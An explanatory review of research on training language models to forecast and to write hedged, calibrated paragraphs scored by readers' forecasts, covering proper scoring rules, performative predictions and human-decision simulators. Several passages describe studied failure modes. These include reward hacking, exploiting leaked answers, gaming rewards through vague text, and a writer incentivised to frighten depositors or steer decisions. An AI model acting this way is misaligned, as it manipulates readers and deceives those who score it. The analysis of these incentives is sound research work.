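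In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) generated questions from news articles. DeepSeek v3 drafted up to three questions per article, each with a short answer taken word for word from the text. One question was who would be confirmed as prime minister of Ukraine by 17 July 2025. A second model, Llama-4-Maverick, rejected questions that the article didn't settle, chose the best of the rest, and rewrote any wording that revealed the answer. About 248,000 articles produced 745,000 draft questions, of which 52,183 remained after filtering.

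Rewriting the questions mattered a great deal, because more than 40% of those selected contained the answer, despite instructions to leave it out. Training on 30,000 unfiltered questions made the model worse at forecasting than it had been before training, perhaps because it learned to look for leaked answers. The model did better when trained on 10,000 fully filtered questions than on 30,000 from which only the leaks had been removed.

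They took evidence from fixed monthly snapshots of the news, stopping a month before each resolution date. They avoided online search because a search engine with a date limit can still return an article that its publisher updated after the event, and later events can affect the ranking of results. Late reporting is still a problem with snapshots. If an article describes something that happened weeks earlier, the recorded resolution date is too late and the evidence may include the answer. For the test set, they used a model with web search to find the earliest date on which each answer was public, then checked the remaining questions by hand. Doing the same for the training set would have cost too much.

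### Single outcomes and market prices

A real event happens only once, so the better forecast can score worse by chance. Suppose an event has a true probability of 80%, and one text leads the reader to forecast 80% while another leads to 60%. Under the Brier score, the better text scores 0.12 better if the event happens and 0.28 worse if it doesn't. On average it scores 0.04 better, but one time in five training favors the worse text. The standard deviation of the difference is 0.16, so it takes about 64 such questions before the average advantage is twice its standard error.

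Forecasts could be scored against a market price instead of the outcome. If the price is also 80%, the better text gains exactly 0.04 every time. But the reader then scores best by matching the price, even when it's wrong, so the writer can't learn to beat the market. Heavily traded questions also attract published commentary, and a writer could do well on them by repeating what others have said.

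*Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* used real outcomes for training and prices only as a benchmark. Its results show both sides of this trade-off.

| Forecaster on the 1,265 test questions | Brier score (lower is better) | Expected calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| The 14-billion-parameter model before training | 0.215 | 0.089 |
| OpenAI's o1, a much larger model | 0.202 | 0.093 |
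| The trained model, seven forecasts combined | 0.190 | 0.062 |
| Polymarket price | 0.151 | 0.043 |

The market was far more accurate than any model, so its prices would make decent training targets. But on questions where the market price was between 40% and 60%, simulated bets based on the trained model's forecasts won 11.8 percentage points more often than the prices implied. Training on prices would have discouraged those forecasts. The trained model in the table was also trained on 100,000 extra questions, generated by a language model from sources such as news articles. With only the 10,000 market questions, and without combining forecasts, the same training method scored 0.199. Comparing that score with the one in the table doesn't separate the effect of the extra questions from that of combining seven forecasts.

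Chandak and colleagues instead reduce the noise by asking open questions. A model can get a yes-or-no question right half the time with bad reasoning, but it will rarely guess the name of a prime minister correctly. However, the reward of Damani and colleagues averages $p^2$ when the model honestly reports a probability $p$ of being right, so a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.01 on average, hardly more than the zero for giving up. The model trained on this reward answered "Unknown" with almost no confidence about 40% of the time. Adding a further point for a correct answer raised the expected reward to $p + p^2$, or 0.11 for the same guess, and "Unknown" answers fell to about 4%.

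OpenForecaster8B was trained from Qwen3-8B, a small open model. On 302 questions about events between May and August 2025, it had a better Brier score than GPT-OSS-120B, a model about fifteen times larger. Training also improved its calibration on general knowledge and science tests. Training on open-ended questions alone didn't improve its yes-or-no forecasts, so the final training data included 2,000 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus.

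Both projects trained models to forecast, not to write for readers. Chandak and colleagues left out long-form forecasts because it is unclear how to grade them. One way would be to score the accuracy of the forecast a reader makes after reading the text, and Chandak and colleagues' questions could be reused for this. The writer would get the old news and the topic, and the reader would get the question. This would need to be tested, since the results above don't measure how a reader interprets a paragraph.

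### Answers that come late or never

Some answers arrive too late to train on. Arun, in *Recursive forecasting*, a 2026 post on the blog of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, proposes breaking a long forecast into a chain of short ones. The concern is a model that cares only about reward it will receive soon. Asked about an election three months away, such a model might give whatever answer looks impressive today. In Arun's example the developer asks in August, September and October about an election in November:

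1. In August the model predicts what it will say in September.
2. In September it predicts what it will say in October, and the developer uses this answer to score the August one.
3. In October it forecasts the election, which settles the September score.
4. In November the result settles the October score.

Under the Brier score, the best prediction of a later forecast is the average of its possible values, weighted by their probabilities. If the October forecast will be either 80% or 40% with equal chance, depending on the polls, the best September answer is 60%. That is also the right September probability for the election outcome if the October forecasts are accurate. Scoring each forecast against the next one therefore rewards earlier forecasts for accuracy about the election, as long as the later ones are accurate.

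Bias can also pass along the chain. Suppose a model is biased towards optimistic answers, so that it maximises its expected reward plus $k\hat p$, where $\hat p$ is its forecast and $k$ measures the strength of the bias. If $m$ is the average forecast it expects at the next step, it maximises $-(\hat p - m)^2 + k\hat p$, which is highest at $\hat p = m + k/2$. With $k = 0.04$, each forecast adds two percentage points, so the August answer is six points too high. Arun expects training to correct this, because each shift shows up as an error one step later, but the post reports no experiment. The method also needs a true result at the end of the chain, because otherwise a model could be rewarded for any forecasts that were consistent with each other.

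A recursive chain therefore doesn't help with questions that never resolve. Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* gives the example of conceptual clarification, where it is hard to say what makes a text clarifying rather than just satisfying. People judge this poorly as they read, so rewarding texts they find helpful could easily train the model to be persuasive. Forethought suggests looking for forms of self-play that we have some reason to think would lead towards the truth, but it has no worked-out design.

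A partial substitute is to ask readers checkable questions that the clarification should help them answer. For example, if a text separates two meanings of "risk", a test could measure whether its readers then interpret medical statistics correctly. This works only for clarifications with consequences someone can check, and a text could improve readers' answers while getting the concept wrong.

### When the text changes the outcome

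Everything so far assumes that the text does not affect the answer. A published forecast about a bank can violate this assumption. If depositors read that a run is likely, they withdraw their money, and the run becomes more likely.

Let $g(\hat p)$ be the probability of a run after the bank's depositors have seen the forecast $\hat p$. Under the usual assumption $g$ is constant. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, study what happens when it isn't. They call a forecast honest if $g(\hat p) = \hat p$, so that it is still right after people have reacted to it. There may be several such forecasts. Suppose that a forecast of 60% leads to a run 60% of the time and a forecast of 95% leads to a run 95% of the time. The expected log scores are

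$$0.6\log 0.6 + 0.4\log 0.4 = -0.67, \qquad 0.95\log 0.95 + 0.05\log 0.05 = -0.20.$$

Both forecasts are honest, but the second gets a higher reward because it makes the world more predictable, so a writer trained on this reward has an incentive to frighten the depositors.

The same thing happens with every strictly proper score. The expected score of an honest forecast is a convex function of the probability, so a self-confirming forecast that lies between two others is never the best of them. Often the best forecast isn't even honest. In the bank-run example that Oesterheld and colleagues give,

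$$g(\hat p) = \hat p - \tfrac{3}{2}(\hat p - 0.1)(\hat p - 0.6)(\hat p - 0.9),$$

and the self-confirming forecasts are 10%, 60% and 90%. The log score is highest at a forecast of about 97%, after which a run happens 94% of the time. The expected score there is −0.25, compared with −0.33 for the honest forecasts of 10% and 90%. The best forecast on the reassuring side, about 5%, scores −0.30. So this score rewards both causing the run and exaggerating it.

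Changing the score helps only a little. For yes-or-no events, Oesterheld and colleagues can construct a proper score whose best forecast is arbitrarily close to honest, if the designer knows a limit on how strongly forecasts affect outcomes. But such a score penalizes errors at some probabilities exponentially more than at others, and it still favours an extreme self-confirming forecast over a moderate one. They also prove that no proper score can bring the best forecast arbitrarily close to honest when there are three or more outcomes.

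It is more practical to choose questions whose answers are fixed before the writer starts, such as quiz questions or questions about past events, so that no candidate text can raise its reward by changing the answer. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest that a model trained on historical data may never learn to take its own influence into account. The danger arises when developers publish a model's texts and train on the outcomes that follow. Forethought thinks self-affecting forecasts will become a serious problem only when people trust AI forecasters a great deal. But Arun gives an example that requires only a few readers, in which several AI companies see a forecast that their competitors will rush ahead, and each one speeds up in response.

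A text can also change the recorded outcome without changing the event, if the person or model who later decides what happened has read it. Della Penna (2026), in *Beyond Self-Resolution*, argues that advice should influence the decision but not the label used to score the adviser. He measures the influence on the label by $\varepsilon$, the largest shift in the label's probabilities that the adviser's report can cause. If a different label can change the adviser's score by at most $L$, the advantage of truthful advice shrinks by at most $2L\varepsilon$. With $L = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.05$, it could shrink by up to 0.1, which is more than the 0.04 difference between the 80% and 60% forecasts above. Whoever judges the outcome should therefore not see the writer's text.

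### When only the chosen action's outcome is seen

A related problem arises with advice, even when forecasts don't change how well an action works. Suppose one drug works in 60% of patients and another in 5%, and the doctor prescribes whichever looks better in the text. An honest text leads the doctor to prescribe the first drug and earns an expected log score of −0.67. A text that says the first drug never works, but is honest about the second, leads the doctor to prescribe the second and earns a higher expected score of −0.20. The false claim goes undetected because the first drug is never prescribed. *General Truthfulness Characterizations Via Convex Analysis* (2012) attributes the failure to the fact that only one decision is made, so only one of the forecasts is checked against an outcome.

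Labelled decisions like those of Shu and colleagues avoid this, because the label shows how either choice would have turned out. Economists and computer scientists have developed decision scoring rules for decisions with real consequences. These rules score an expert whose forecasts determine what someone does. According to Oesterheld and colleagues, Othman and Sandholm (2010) showed that an ordinary proper score can reward misreporting in such cases, and Chen and co-authors (2014) proposed random choice as a remedy.

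The remedy gives every action some chance and divides the score by that chance. If the doctor chooses action $a$ with probability $\phi_a$, and $S_a$ is an ordinary proper score for the forecast about $a$, the expected total is

$$\sum_a \phi_a \,\mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{S_a}{\phi_a}\right] = \sum_a \mathbb{E}[S_a].$$

*Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems* (2022) notes that the probabilities cancel, so the writer gains nothing by steering the choice. In the drug example, the expected reward is −0.87 for a text that is honest about both drugs and −2.97 for one that puts the first drug's success rate at 1%. But the doctor must sometimes prescribe the drug that looks worse, which harms patients. It also makes training noisy, because if it happens one time in twenty, the reward in those cases is multiplied by twenty. A simulated doctor doesn't solve this,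 because the outcome still has to come from a real patient.

Oesterheld and Conitzer prove in *Decision Scoring Rules* that if the decision-maker always follows the recommendation, a proper rule can give a strict incentive to recommend the best action and report its expected benefit accurately, but not to report any other detail of what the action will lead to accurately. A simple rule gives a score of $\hat\mu u - \hat\mu^2/2$, where $\hat\mu$ is the predicted benefit and $u$ is the actual benefit, on a scale where benefits are never negative. If the true average benefit is $\mu$, the best prediction is $\hat\mu = \mu$, and the expected score is $\mu^2/2$. With a benefit of 1 for a cure and 0 otherwise, the expected score is 0.18 for recommending the first drug and about 0.001 for recommending the second.

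Oesterheld and Conitzer interpret such rules as selling the expert shares in the decision-maker's project. A writer with shares gains when the project succeeds, so it has no reason to prefer a predictable failure. However, the rule doesn't reward an honest account of the risks. If one treatment usually helps a little and another helps a lot but only rarely, and their average benefit is the same, the writer gains nothing by telling the patient which is which.

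Another possible fix is to make experts compete. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) pairs the choice of action with a zero-sum score, under which one expert's gain is another's loss. Steering the doctor towards a predictable drug makes accuracy easier for everyone, so it gives no expert an advantage. Della Penna notes that the incentive to steer disappears only under the paper's conditions. A developer would also need at least two writers that don't collude.

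## Training paragraphs that let a reader make calibrated forecasts

Band and colleagues built their system in 2024 on Llama 2 7B, so their results come from a small model that is now several generations old. Their procedure still appears to be the most complete published example of using a reader's forecasts to train a model that writes long text. It aims for a property they call linguistic calibration. A writer is linguistically calibrated for a particular reader if the forecasts that reader makes from the writer's texts are calibrated. An earlier definition by Mielke and colleagues (2022) covered only a single claim with a single stated confidence.

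The experiments test calibration for the reader's favoured answer. For every confidence level $\beta$, it requires

$$\Pr\bigl(\text{the favoured answer is right} \,\bigm|\, \max_k f(x,z)_k = \beta\bigr) = \beta .$$

A calibrated top probability is enough for a reader who must either answer or say "I don't know." If the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer and 0.3 for "I don't know," the reader should answer whenever the top probability is above 70%. Calibration depends on which questions the reader faces, so a writer can be calibrated on trivia but badly overconfident on biomedicine.

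### From quiz questions to requests for a paragraph

The questions came from TriviaQA, a public collection of quiz questions with known answers. A larger model, Claude 2, turned each question into a request for a paragraph. One request asks for a paragraph about the classic book in which a boy hides in a ship's apple barrel (*Treasure Island*).

The conversion hides the question itself from the writer, but the writer can easily guess what the reader will be asked, and after training it often opens with its candidate answers and their percentages. A request for a paragraph about Robert Louis Stevenson would have been a much better test of whether the writer can anticipate what readers need.

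### Summary distillation

Reinforcement learning strengthens what the writer already does some of the time, so the writer needs some ability to state its confidence before that stage begins. Band and colleagues taught it this in a step they call summary distillation, using 10,000 of the questions.

1. Llama 2 7B, prompted with eight example paragraphs, writes eight different paragraphs for the same request.
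2. Claude merges them into one paragraph and attaches a confidence to each claim according to how many of the eight contain it.
3. The researchers fine-tune Llama 2 7B to produce the merged paragraph directly from the request.

If six of the eight paragraphs name *Treasure Island* and two name other books, the merged paragraph should give *Treasure Island* about 75% confidence. Some confidences are percentages and others are phrases such as "I am fairly sure".

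Later evidence supports showing the model several of its own answers. *SelfReflect* (2025) measures how closely a written summary matches the distribution of answers a model would give. It found that models can summarise their uncertainty faithfully if they are given several of their own sampled outputs.

However, the samples can agree and still be wrong. If all eight paragraphs repeat the same mistake, the merged paragraph states it confidently, and fine-tuning teaches the writer to do the same. The writer's training doesn't use the true answers until the next stage.

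### The surrogate reader

Reinforcement learning ran for 1,500 steps with 512 paragraphs each, or about 768,000 readings. Band and colleagues trained a surrogate reader to imitate Claude because they wanted to avoid calling a large commercial model inside the training loop.

An answer can be any short string of words, so the surrogate can't output a probability for every possible answer. The researchers therefore split reading into two steps. An answer extractor lists the answers to the question that appear in the paragraph. A probability model then takes the question, the paragraph and one answer, and returns a number between 0 and 1. Any answer not on the list gets zero.

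For training data, the distilled writer produced paragraphs for another 20,000 questions, and Claude did both operations on each paragraph. The extractor, a 3-billion-parameter model called RedPajama, learned to reproduce Claude's lists. The probability model started as a copy of the distilled writer and learned to reproduce Claude's probability for each listed answer and for the true one. The extractor is smaller only because everything had to fit in the memory of eight graphics processors.

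They argue that a small model can do this job because reading is not fundamentally hard. That is plausible when a paragraph gives "a 75% chance" to one book and 15% to another, since the surrogate only has to copy the numbers, but less plausible when the paragraph uses "I believe" or "possibly" and the surrogate has to supply the number itself.

### The reward and its normalisation term

The probability model judges each answer separately, so nothing forces its numbers to add up to 1. Suppose a paragraph endorses two rival answers with equal enthusiasm and the surrogate gives each a probability of 1. The log score is then zero, the best possible, whichever of the two is right. The reward therefore includes a penalty for totals other than 1:

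$$R = \log \tilde f_y \;-\; \lambda\,\Bigl|\,1-\sum_k \tilde f_k\Bigr| \;+\; C ,$$

where $\tilde f$ is the surrogate's forecast and $y$ is the true answer.

The penalty has to be heavy enough to cancel what the writer gains from inflated totals. Write $Z$ for the sum of the surrogate's probabilities. If the writer could make the surrogate multiply every correct probability by $Z$, the log score would rise by $\log Z$ and the penalty would be $\lambda|Z-1|$. Band and colleagues prove that scaling is the best the writer can do at any given total, so the true probabilities $p$ beat any other forecast by at least

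$$\mathbb{E}[R(p,y)] - \mathbb{E}[R(\tilde f,y)] \;\ge\; \lambda\,|Z-1| - \log Z .$$

Because $\log Z$ is less than $Z-1$ for every $Z$ other than 1, the right side is positive whenever $\lambda > 1$ and the total is not 1. If the total is 1, the result follows from the propriety of the log score. With $\lambda$ below 1, the proof fails and the reward is no longer proper. For example, if two answers are each 50% likely and $\lambda = 0.5$, the honest forecast has an expected reward of −0.69 (leaving out $C$), while giving both answers a probability of 1 gets $0 - 0.5 = -0.5$. With $\lambda = 5$, the value used in training, that second forecast gets −5.

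A weight of exactly 1 would also satisfy the inequality, but it would give very little incentive to correct small errors in the total. A forecast that added up to 1.01 would lose only 0.00005 on balance, compared with 0.04 at $\lambda = 5$.

The constant $C$, also set to 5, is the same for every text, so it doesn't change which one is best. The researchers included it because they found that it reduced reward hacking. They also set a floor of 0.01% under the probability of the true answer, so the log score can't fall below −9.2. The score is −9.2 whenever the extractor misses the true answer, even if the paragraph gave it prominently.

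The training algorithm was proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which limits how far a single update can move the model. PPO compares each paragraph's reward with the reward predicted by a separate network, whereas GRPO compares it with the rewards of other paragraphs for the same request. The KL penalty, with $\beta = 0.1$, kept the writer close to the model produced by summary distillation.

To pick the final model, the researchers took the five saved versions of the writer with the highest surrogate rewards, had Claude read each one's paragraphs on 1,000 further questions, and kept the version with the lowest calibration error. They used Claude because they didn't trust the surrogate to make the final choice.

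### Results with a simulated reader

The main comparison is with a writer trained from the same starting model on the same questions, but with a different reward. A reward model judged whether each of that writer's paragraphs contained the right answer, with no credit for hedging. Both writers trained only on TriviaQA. The table gives accuracy (the share of questions on which the reader's favoured answer was right) and expected calibration error, with Claude as the reader. SciQ consists of school and college science questions, and BioASQ of biomedical questions written by experts.

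| Writer | TriviaQA | Jeopardy | SciQ | BioASQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B trained on correctness | 63.3%, 0.367 | 64.1%, 0.359 | 56.1%, 0.439 | 38.0%, 0.620 |
| Llama 2 7B after summary distillation | 61.0%, 0.166 | 62.5%, 0.162 | 54.9%, 0.313 | 38.5%, 0.389 |
| The same after reinforcement learning | 64.7%, 0.108 | 65.7%, 0.088 | 56.9%, 0.213 | 38.9%, 0.342 |
| Merged paragraphs made afresh for each test question | 63.7%, 0.112 | 64.5%, 0.104 | 57.9%, 0.295 | 40.4%, 0.374 |
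| GPT-4 with no examples | 78.0%, 0.220 | 77.6%, 0.224 | 66.2%, 0.338 | 62.1%, 0.379 |
| GPT-4 shown eight merged paragraphs | 80.4%, 0.119 | 80.3%, 0.130 | 70.5%, 0.225 | 61.4%, 0.281 |

Reinforcement learning lowered the calibration error in every column and raised accuracy. In one pass, the trained writer did about as well as the method in the fourth row, which needs eight paragraphs and a call to Claude for each question. On BioASQ the trained writer remained far too confident. Readers were right 39% of the time there, and if the calibration error was all overconfidence, they gave their favoured answer a probability of about 73% on average.

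In the published apple-barrel example, the correctness-trained writer gives the correct answer, *Treasure Island*, without hedging, and the calibrated writer gives it 75%. Another published example asks what Hiram Percy Maxim invented for guns, which was the silencer. The correctness-trained writer credits him with the Maxim machine gun. The calibrated writer gives 50% to the Maxim gun, 25% to the silencer and 25% to "the machine gun", which is the same wrong answer as the Maxim gun. Over the two questions, a reader who takes each writer literally gets a total log score of −1.67 from the calibrated writer and −9.21 from the correctness-trained one, using the training floor.

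The calibration errors in the table need careful reading, though, because Band and colleagues assumed that readers give full confidence to paragraphs without hedges. The correctness-trained writer's error is therefore its share of wrong answers, and almost any hedging would have reduced it. If all of that writer's paragraphs had included "I am 63% sure", which matches its accuracy on TriviaQA, its calibration errors would have been about 0, 0.01, 0.07 and 0.25. These are lower than the trained writer's errors in all four columns, but readers would have learned nothing about which answers to doubt.

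The trained writer did better. On TriviaQA, its readers' confidences covered a wide range, and accuracy rose with confidence roughly as it should. But the tables report only accuracy and calibration error, when a single proper score would have settled the comparison. Readers sometimes gave the true answer zero probability, which made the log score infinite and therefore unusable, but the Brier score would have stayed finite.

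### Readers who ignore what they know

Band and colleagues told both Claude and the human readers to ignore anything they already knew about the answer. They wanted to study people who rely heavily on the model, and without the instruction Claude could have answered many of the questions whatever the paragraph contained. The results therefore don't cover readers with their own opinions, such as the doctor who already suspects condition B.

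*KnowledgeGain* (2026) lets a simulated reader use its prior knowledge and measures what a science news article adds. The reader answers questions from background knowledge, reads the article, writes a short note of what it remembers, and answers again using only the note. This is closer to how people use an article they read yesterday. The researchers derived several types of simulated reader from a study with people, and they compare the simulation with human readers on how often answers are right, wrong or "I don't know". The method measures whether readers learned what the source claims, so an article that faithfully reports a mistaken study would still score well.

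### Results with people

Band and colleagues also had crowdworkers read paragraphs for 1,008 TriviaQA questions, with one paragraph from each of three writers.

| Writer | Accuracy | Expected calibration error (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on correctness | 59.6% | 0.404 (0.374 to 0.434) |
| After summary distillation | 57.4% | 0.163 (0.135 to 0.192) |
| After reinforcement learning | 60.1% | 0.116 (0.091 to 0.145) |

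These figures are close to those with Claude as the reader, which suggests that the writer hadn't just learned to get high scores from a small surrogate reader. The intervals in the last two rows overlap, so it is less clear from the human data how much reinforcement learning added to distillation.

This is weaker evidence about human forecasting than it seems, because the crowdworkers didn't have to forecast anything. They saw the correct answer alongside the question and the paragraph. Taking the paragraph literally, they reported how much confidence it gave to its favoured answer and whether that answer was right.

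They were also selected. Of 117 people who took a first test, 32 passed, and the best 15 on an hour-long second test went on to the main task. The researchers then dropped five whose judgements no longer agreed well with Claude's and removed their labels. Even after that selection, people's confidence readings for the trained writer's paragraphs correlated with Claude's at only 0.63, compared with 0.89 between people on a small sample that more than one person read. Claude evidently read some hedges differently from how people did.

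Many of the trained writer's hedges are percentages, which leave little room for interpretation. Band and colleagues left vaguer hedges to future work, and *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) addresses them. Claude Sonnet 4.6 listed hedging expressions ranging from "my random guess is" to near-certainty. Three small open models then rated, from 0 to 100, how confident sentences using each expression sounded, ignoring whether the content was true. The researchers fitted a probability distribution to each expression's ratings, so a hedge like "probably" corresponds to a spread of confidence levels instead of a single number. The system uses the resulting lexicon to adjust a text after a model has written it. Because the raters are models, the lexicon would need to be checked against people's judgments before anyone relied on it for human readers.

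### Biographies scored claim by claim

During training, the reward for each paragraph depended on one question, so a paragraph about Maxim might contain six other claims that were not scored directly. To test whether the hedges on such claims were informative, Band and colleagues asked the writer for short biographies of 500 people from Wikipedia, a task it had not been trained on.

Claude 2 split each biography into single claims, removed the subjective ones, and checked the rest against Wikipedia. It also assigned a confidence to each claim, copying percentages where the text gave them. It converted verbal hedges to percentages using a short table, which was based on a study of how people interpret such words and set "likely" at 75% and "possible" at 30%.

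| Writer | Share of claims correct | Expected calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B trained on correctness | 39.9% | 0.601 |
| Llama 2 7B after summary distillation | 44.5% | 0.301 |
| The same after reinforcement learning | 46.8% | 0.266 |
| GPT-4 | 71.8% | 0.282 |
| GPT-4 asked to state its uncertainty | 76.0% | 0.210 |

The hedges carried over to a new task and to claims throughout the paragraph. But the calibration error was still more than twice the error on TriviaQA, and asking GPT-4 for probabilities worked better than training the smaller model.

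Surprisingly, the distilled writer, which had not yet trained on any true answers, scored higher in the accuracy column than the writer trained on correctness. Band and colleagues attribute this to less precise claims, which still count as correct. A writer that calls someone "a renowned engineer" is right more often than one that gives a year of birth. Because the percentage of correct claims doesn't measure detail, part of the gain in this table may come from vaguer text that is less useful to the reader. A writer can also game the reward by being vague.

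Later measures deal with part of this problem. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) uses a score that combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of claims that search results support, and recall is the number of supported claims divided by an expected number $K$, capped at 1. With $K = 10$, a text with six supported claims out of eight has a precision of 0.75 and a recall of 0.6, which combine to 0.67. A cautious text with three claims, all supported, has a precision of 1 but a recall of 0.3, so it scores only 0.46. The score penalizes making fewer claims, but not making the same number of vaguer ones, because every supported claim counts equally.

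*Conformal Linguistic Calibration* (2025) treats vagueness as a legitimate way to express doubt. Its method rewrites an uncertain claim as a less specific one that is more likely to be true. For example, "born in 1949" becomes "born in the 1940s". Experiments on two sets of factual questions showed a clear trade-off between accuracy and specificity, and the researchers also fine-tuned a model to choose the level of detail according to its confidence. Measuring both seems better than measuring accuracy alone, because developers can see how much specificity is lost and decide how much to give up.

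### Separating the confidence from the prose

Several later methods have the same aim but don't use a hedged paragraph. In *Reliable Decision-Making via Calibration-Oriented Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Jang, Cho and colleagues (2024) study writers that use retrieved documents. They found that giving a writer a document made it more accurate but also more overconfident. They also object that the earlier 2024 procedure requires fine-tuning three models, that PPO can be unstable, and that the method doesn't apply directly to retrieved documents.

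Their system, CalibRAG, trains a separate forecaster and no longer trains the writer with reinforcement learning. For each training question, the system retrieves twenty documents and writes guidance from each. A language model playing the user reads the guidance and answers ten times, and the share of correct answers becomes the label. The forecaster is trained with the log score to predict that share from the request, the document and a setting for how randomly the simulated user's answers are sampled. For a real question, the system can rank the documents by predicted success before writing any guidance, and it shows the user a probability along with the guidance.

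Jang and colleagues report better accuracy and calibration than earlier methods on several datasets. Confidence is stated as a probability, so it no longer depends on how readers interpret a phrase like "fairly sure". But one number covers the whole text, so readers can't use it to identify which sentence to doubt. The labels also come from simulated users who saw only the guidance, while the eventual user also sees the probability and may reject the guidance because of it. Finally, the system represents cautious and adventurous users with the randomness setting, which is at best a loose model of how people differ.

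Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *LoVeC*, did away with the reader altogether. Their writer puts a confidence from 0 to 10 after each sentence, and a fact-checking model with access to evidence scores the sentence. They chose numerical tags because software can't easily use hedges buried in prose. With the tag $c_i$ and the fact-checker's verdict $t_i$ both rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, the main reward for $n$ sentences is proportional to

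$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(1+\frac{t_i\log c_i+(1-t_i)\log(1-c_i)}{R_{\max}}\right),$$

where $R_{\max}$ is a constant that sets the scale.

Every sentence now contributes to the reward, which fixes the main weakness of scoring one question per paragraph. But the writer also chooses which sentences are scored, and this brings back the problem Damani and colleagues found with the log score. A sentence that is 80% likely to be true has an expected log score of −0.50 even with the best possible tag, while a platitude tagged 10 and an obvious falsehood tagged 0 both score zero. Zhang and colleagues deliberately don't penalise false sentences with low tags. They add a smaller reward for informativeness, so the quality of the text depends on how well that reward works.

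One of their tests avoids the problem by giving every model the same finished text to tag. The trained models, versions of Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B, were better calibrated than the alternatives on both this fixed text and text they wrote themselves. They were also about twenty times faster than methods that compare several sampled responses.

*Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) has Llama 3.1 8B write its claims one at a time, so the text doesn't need to be split into claims afterwards. It trains the model for calibration and factual accuracy in separate stages. It also reports how well the model's confidence separates true claims from false ones. The "63% sure" trick would do no better than chance on that measure.

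### Whether newer models need the training

Models have improved a great deal since Llama 2, so some of the original problem may have gone away without special training. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026) tested five later models on biographies. When the researchers asked a model how confident it was in each claim, the calibration error ranged from 0.09 for GPT-4o to 0.23 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The errors were much larger, between 0.28 and 0.48, when they asked about whole sentences. These figures aren't directly comparable with the 0.266 above, because the confidence came from follow-up questions and not from the biographies themselves.

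So the newer models have some usable information about which claims are doubtful, but their ordinary prose may not convey it. *UNCLE* (2025), a benchmark, found a significant gap between the uncertainty that models express in short answers and in long ones. A model trained to hedge short answers therefore may not hedge a paragraph in the same way, which is a reason to train on long text directly.

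None of this later evidence shows how people would use the hedges in a decision. Shu and colleagues start with a simulated reader fitted to real people's choices.

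## Training explanations on a model of recorded human decisions

HD-RL, a method from Shu and colleagues, trains a language model to write explanations that help people judge whether a person or an AI system wrote a short social media post. The reward comes from a model of choices that people made on the same task.

### Posts, lists and volunteers

The human posts came from the discussion site Reddit and dated from before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so an AI system is unlikely to have written them. Shu and colleagues kept 2,260 posts of 50 to 250 words. GPT-5.4 summarised each one, then wrote a new post of about the same length from the summary, with instructions to sound like a real forum user. The researchers used 60% of the combined 4,520 posts to collect human decisions, 25% to train the writer and 15% for the final test. They kept each original in the same group as its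 rewrite.

For each post in the first group, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 each wrote a list of two to six features, and the researchers kept the two lists that differed most in meaning. Every item begins with "Look for". The researchers instructed the models not to give a verdict because they worried that readers would drift towards it without checking it, whereas a short list of features prompts them to reread the post.

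The 21,263 human decisions came from 2,452 unpaid visitors to the research website and covered 2,712 posts. For each decision, a visitor saw a post with one of its two lists, chose "human" or "AI", and then learned the right answer. Visitors were right 51.3% of the time. Their accuracy was 61.2% on human posts and 41.2% on AI posts, so they answered "human" about 60% of the time for both kinds of post.

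The lists probably contributed to this. Shu and colleagues searched them for words that suggest a human author, such as "awkward" and "typo", and words that suggest an AI system, such as "polished" and "balanced". The appropriate kind of word appeared in 74.4% of the lists for human posts but only 52.8% of the lists for AI posts. People were right about AI posts 65.3% of the time when the list leaned towards AI, and 37.3% of the time when it leaned towards a human author. They seem to have followed these hints, although the two groups of AI posts may have differed in other ways.

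### Fitting the simulated reader

The researchers left a copy of Qwen 3.6 27B unchanged and trained five small networks on top of it, because a language model fine-tuned on 21,263 decisions might have memorised them.

1. The frozen model reads a post and a list, with a prompt that asks who wrote the post.
2. The program takes the 5,120 numbers in the model's last layer, which represent what it has read.
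3. Each small network converts these numbers into a probability that a person would answer "AI".
4. The average of the five probabilities is the simulated reader's output.

The networks learned from the log score on the recorded decisions. If three out of four people answer "AI" for a given post and list, the best output is 75%, even if a person wrote the post. The frozen model's numbers probably also encode an estimate of who wrote the post, but using it improves the networks' score only where it helps predict what people choose.

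### Training the writer

The writer starts as another copy of the same Qwen model. For each list it produces, the simulated reader gives a probability $q$ that a person who sees the list will choose correctly. Leaving out the KL penalty, a list $e$ earns

$$\max(1+\log q,\,-5) \;-\; 0.001\times\text{length}(e),$$

with length in tokens. Suppose an AI system wrote the post. A list that gives $q = 0.65$ earns 0.57 before the length penalty, and one that gives $q = 0.37$ earns about 0.01. Fifty extra tokens cost 0.05, which is roughly what the writer gains by raising $q$ from 0.60 to 0.63. The logarithm isn't quite the right objective for expected accuracy, as an earlier section explained.

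The writer never sees the label identifying the post's author. To earn a high reward, it has to judge for itself who wrote the post and then choose features that lead people to the same judgment.

### The randomised test

The comparison of four writers described earlier, with 693 volunteers and 7,455 decisions, used 678 posts that were left out of training. The table shows the volunteers' adjusted accuracy by who wrote the post, with 95% intervals. Synthetic decisions are those an AI system made in the role of a person.

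| What the writer was trained on | People | Human posts | AI posts | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated reader fitted to human decisions (HD-RL) | 230 | 66.6% (62.8 to 70.1) | 60.7% (56.6 to 64.6) | 63.7% (60.4 to 66.8) |
| Simulated reader fitted to synthetic decisions | 136 | 61.8% (57.0 to 66.4) | 48.2% (43.3 to 53.1) | 55.1% (50.9 to 59.2) |
| Its own correct verdicts | 119 | 61.0% (55.8 to 65.9) | 48.1% (42.7 to 53.6) | 54.6% |
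| An AI judge's preferences | 208 | 57.6% (53.5 to 61.7) | 44.3% (40.1 to 48.5) | 51.0% (47.5 to 54.5) |

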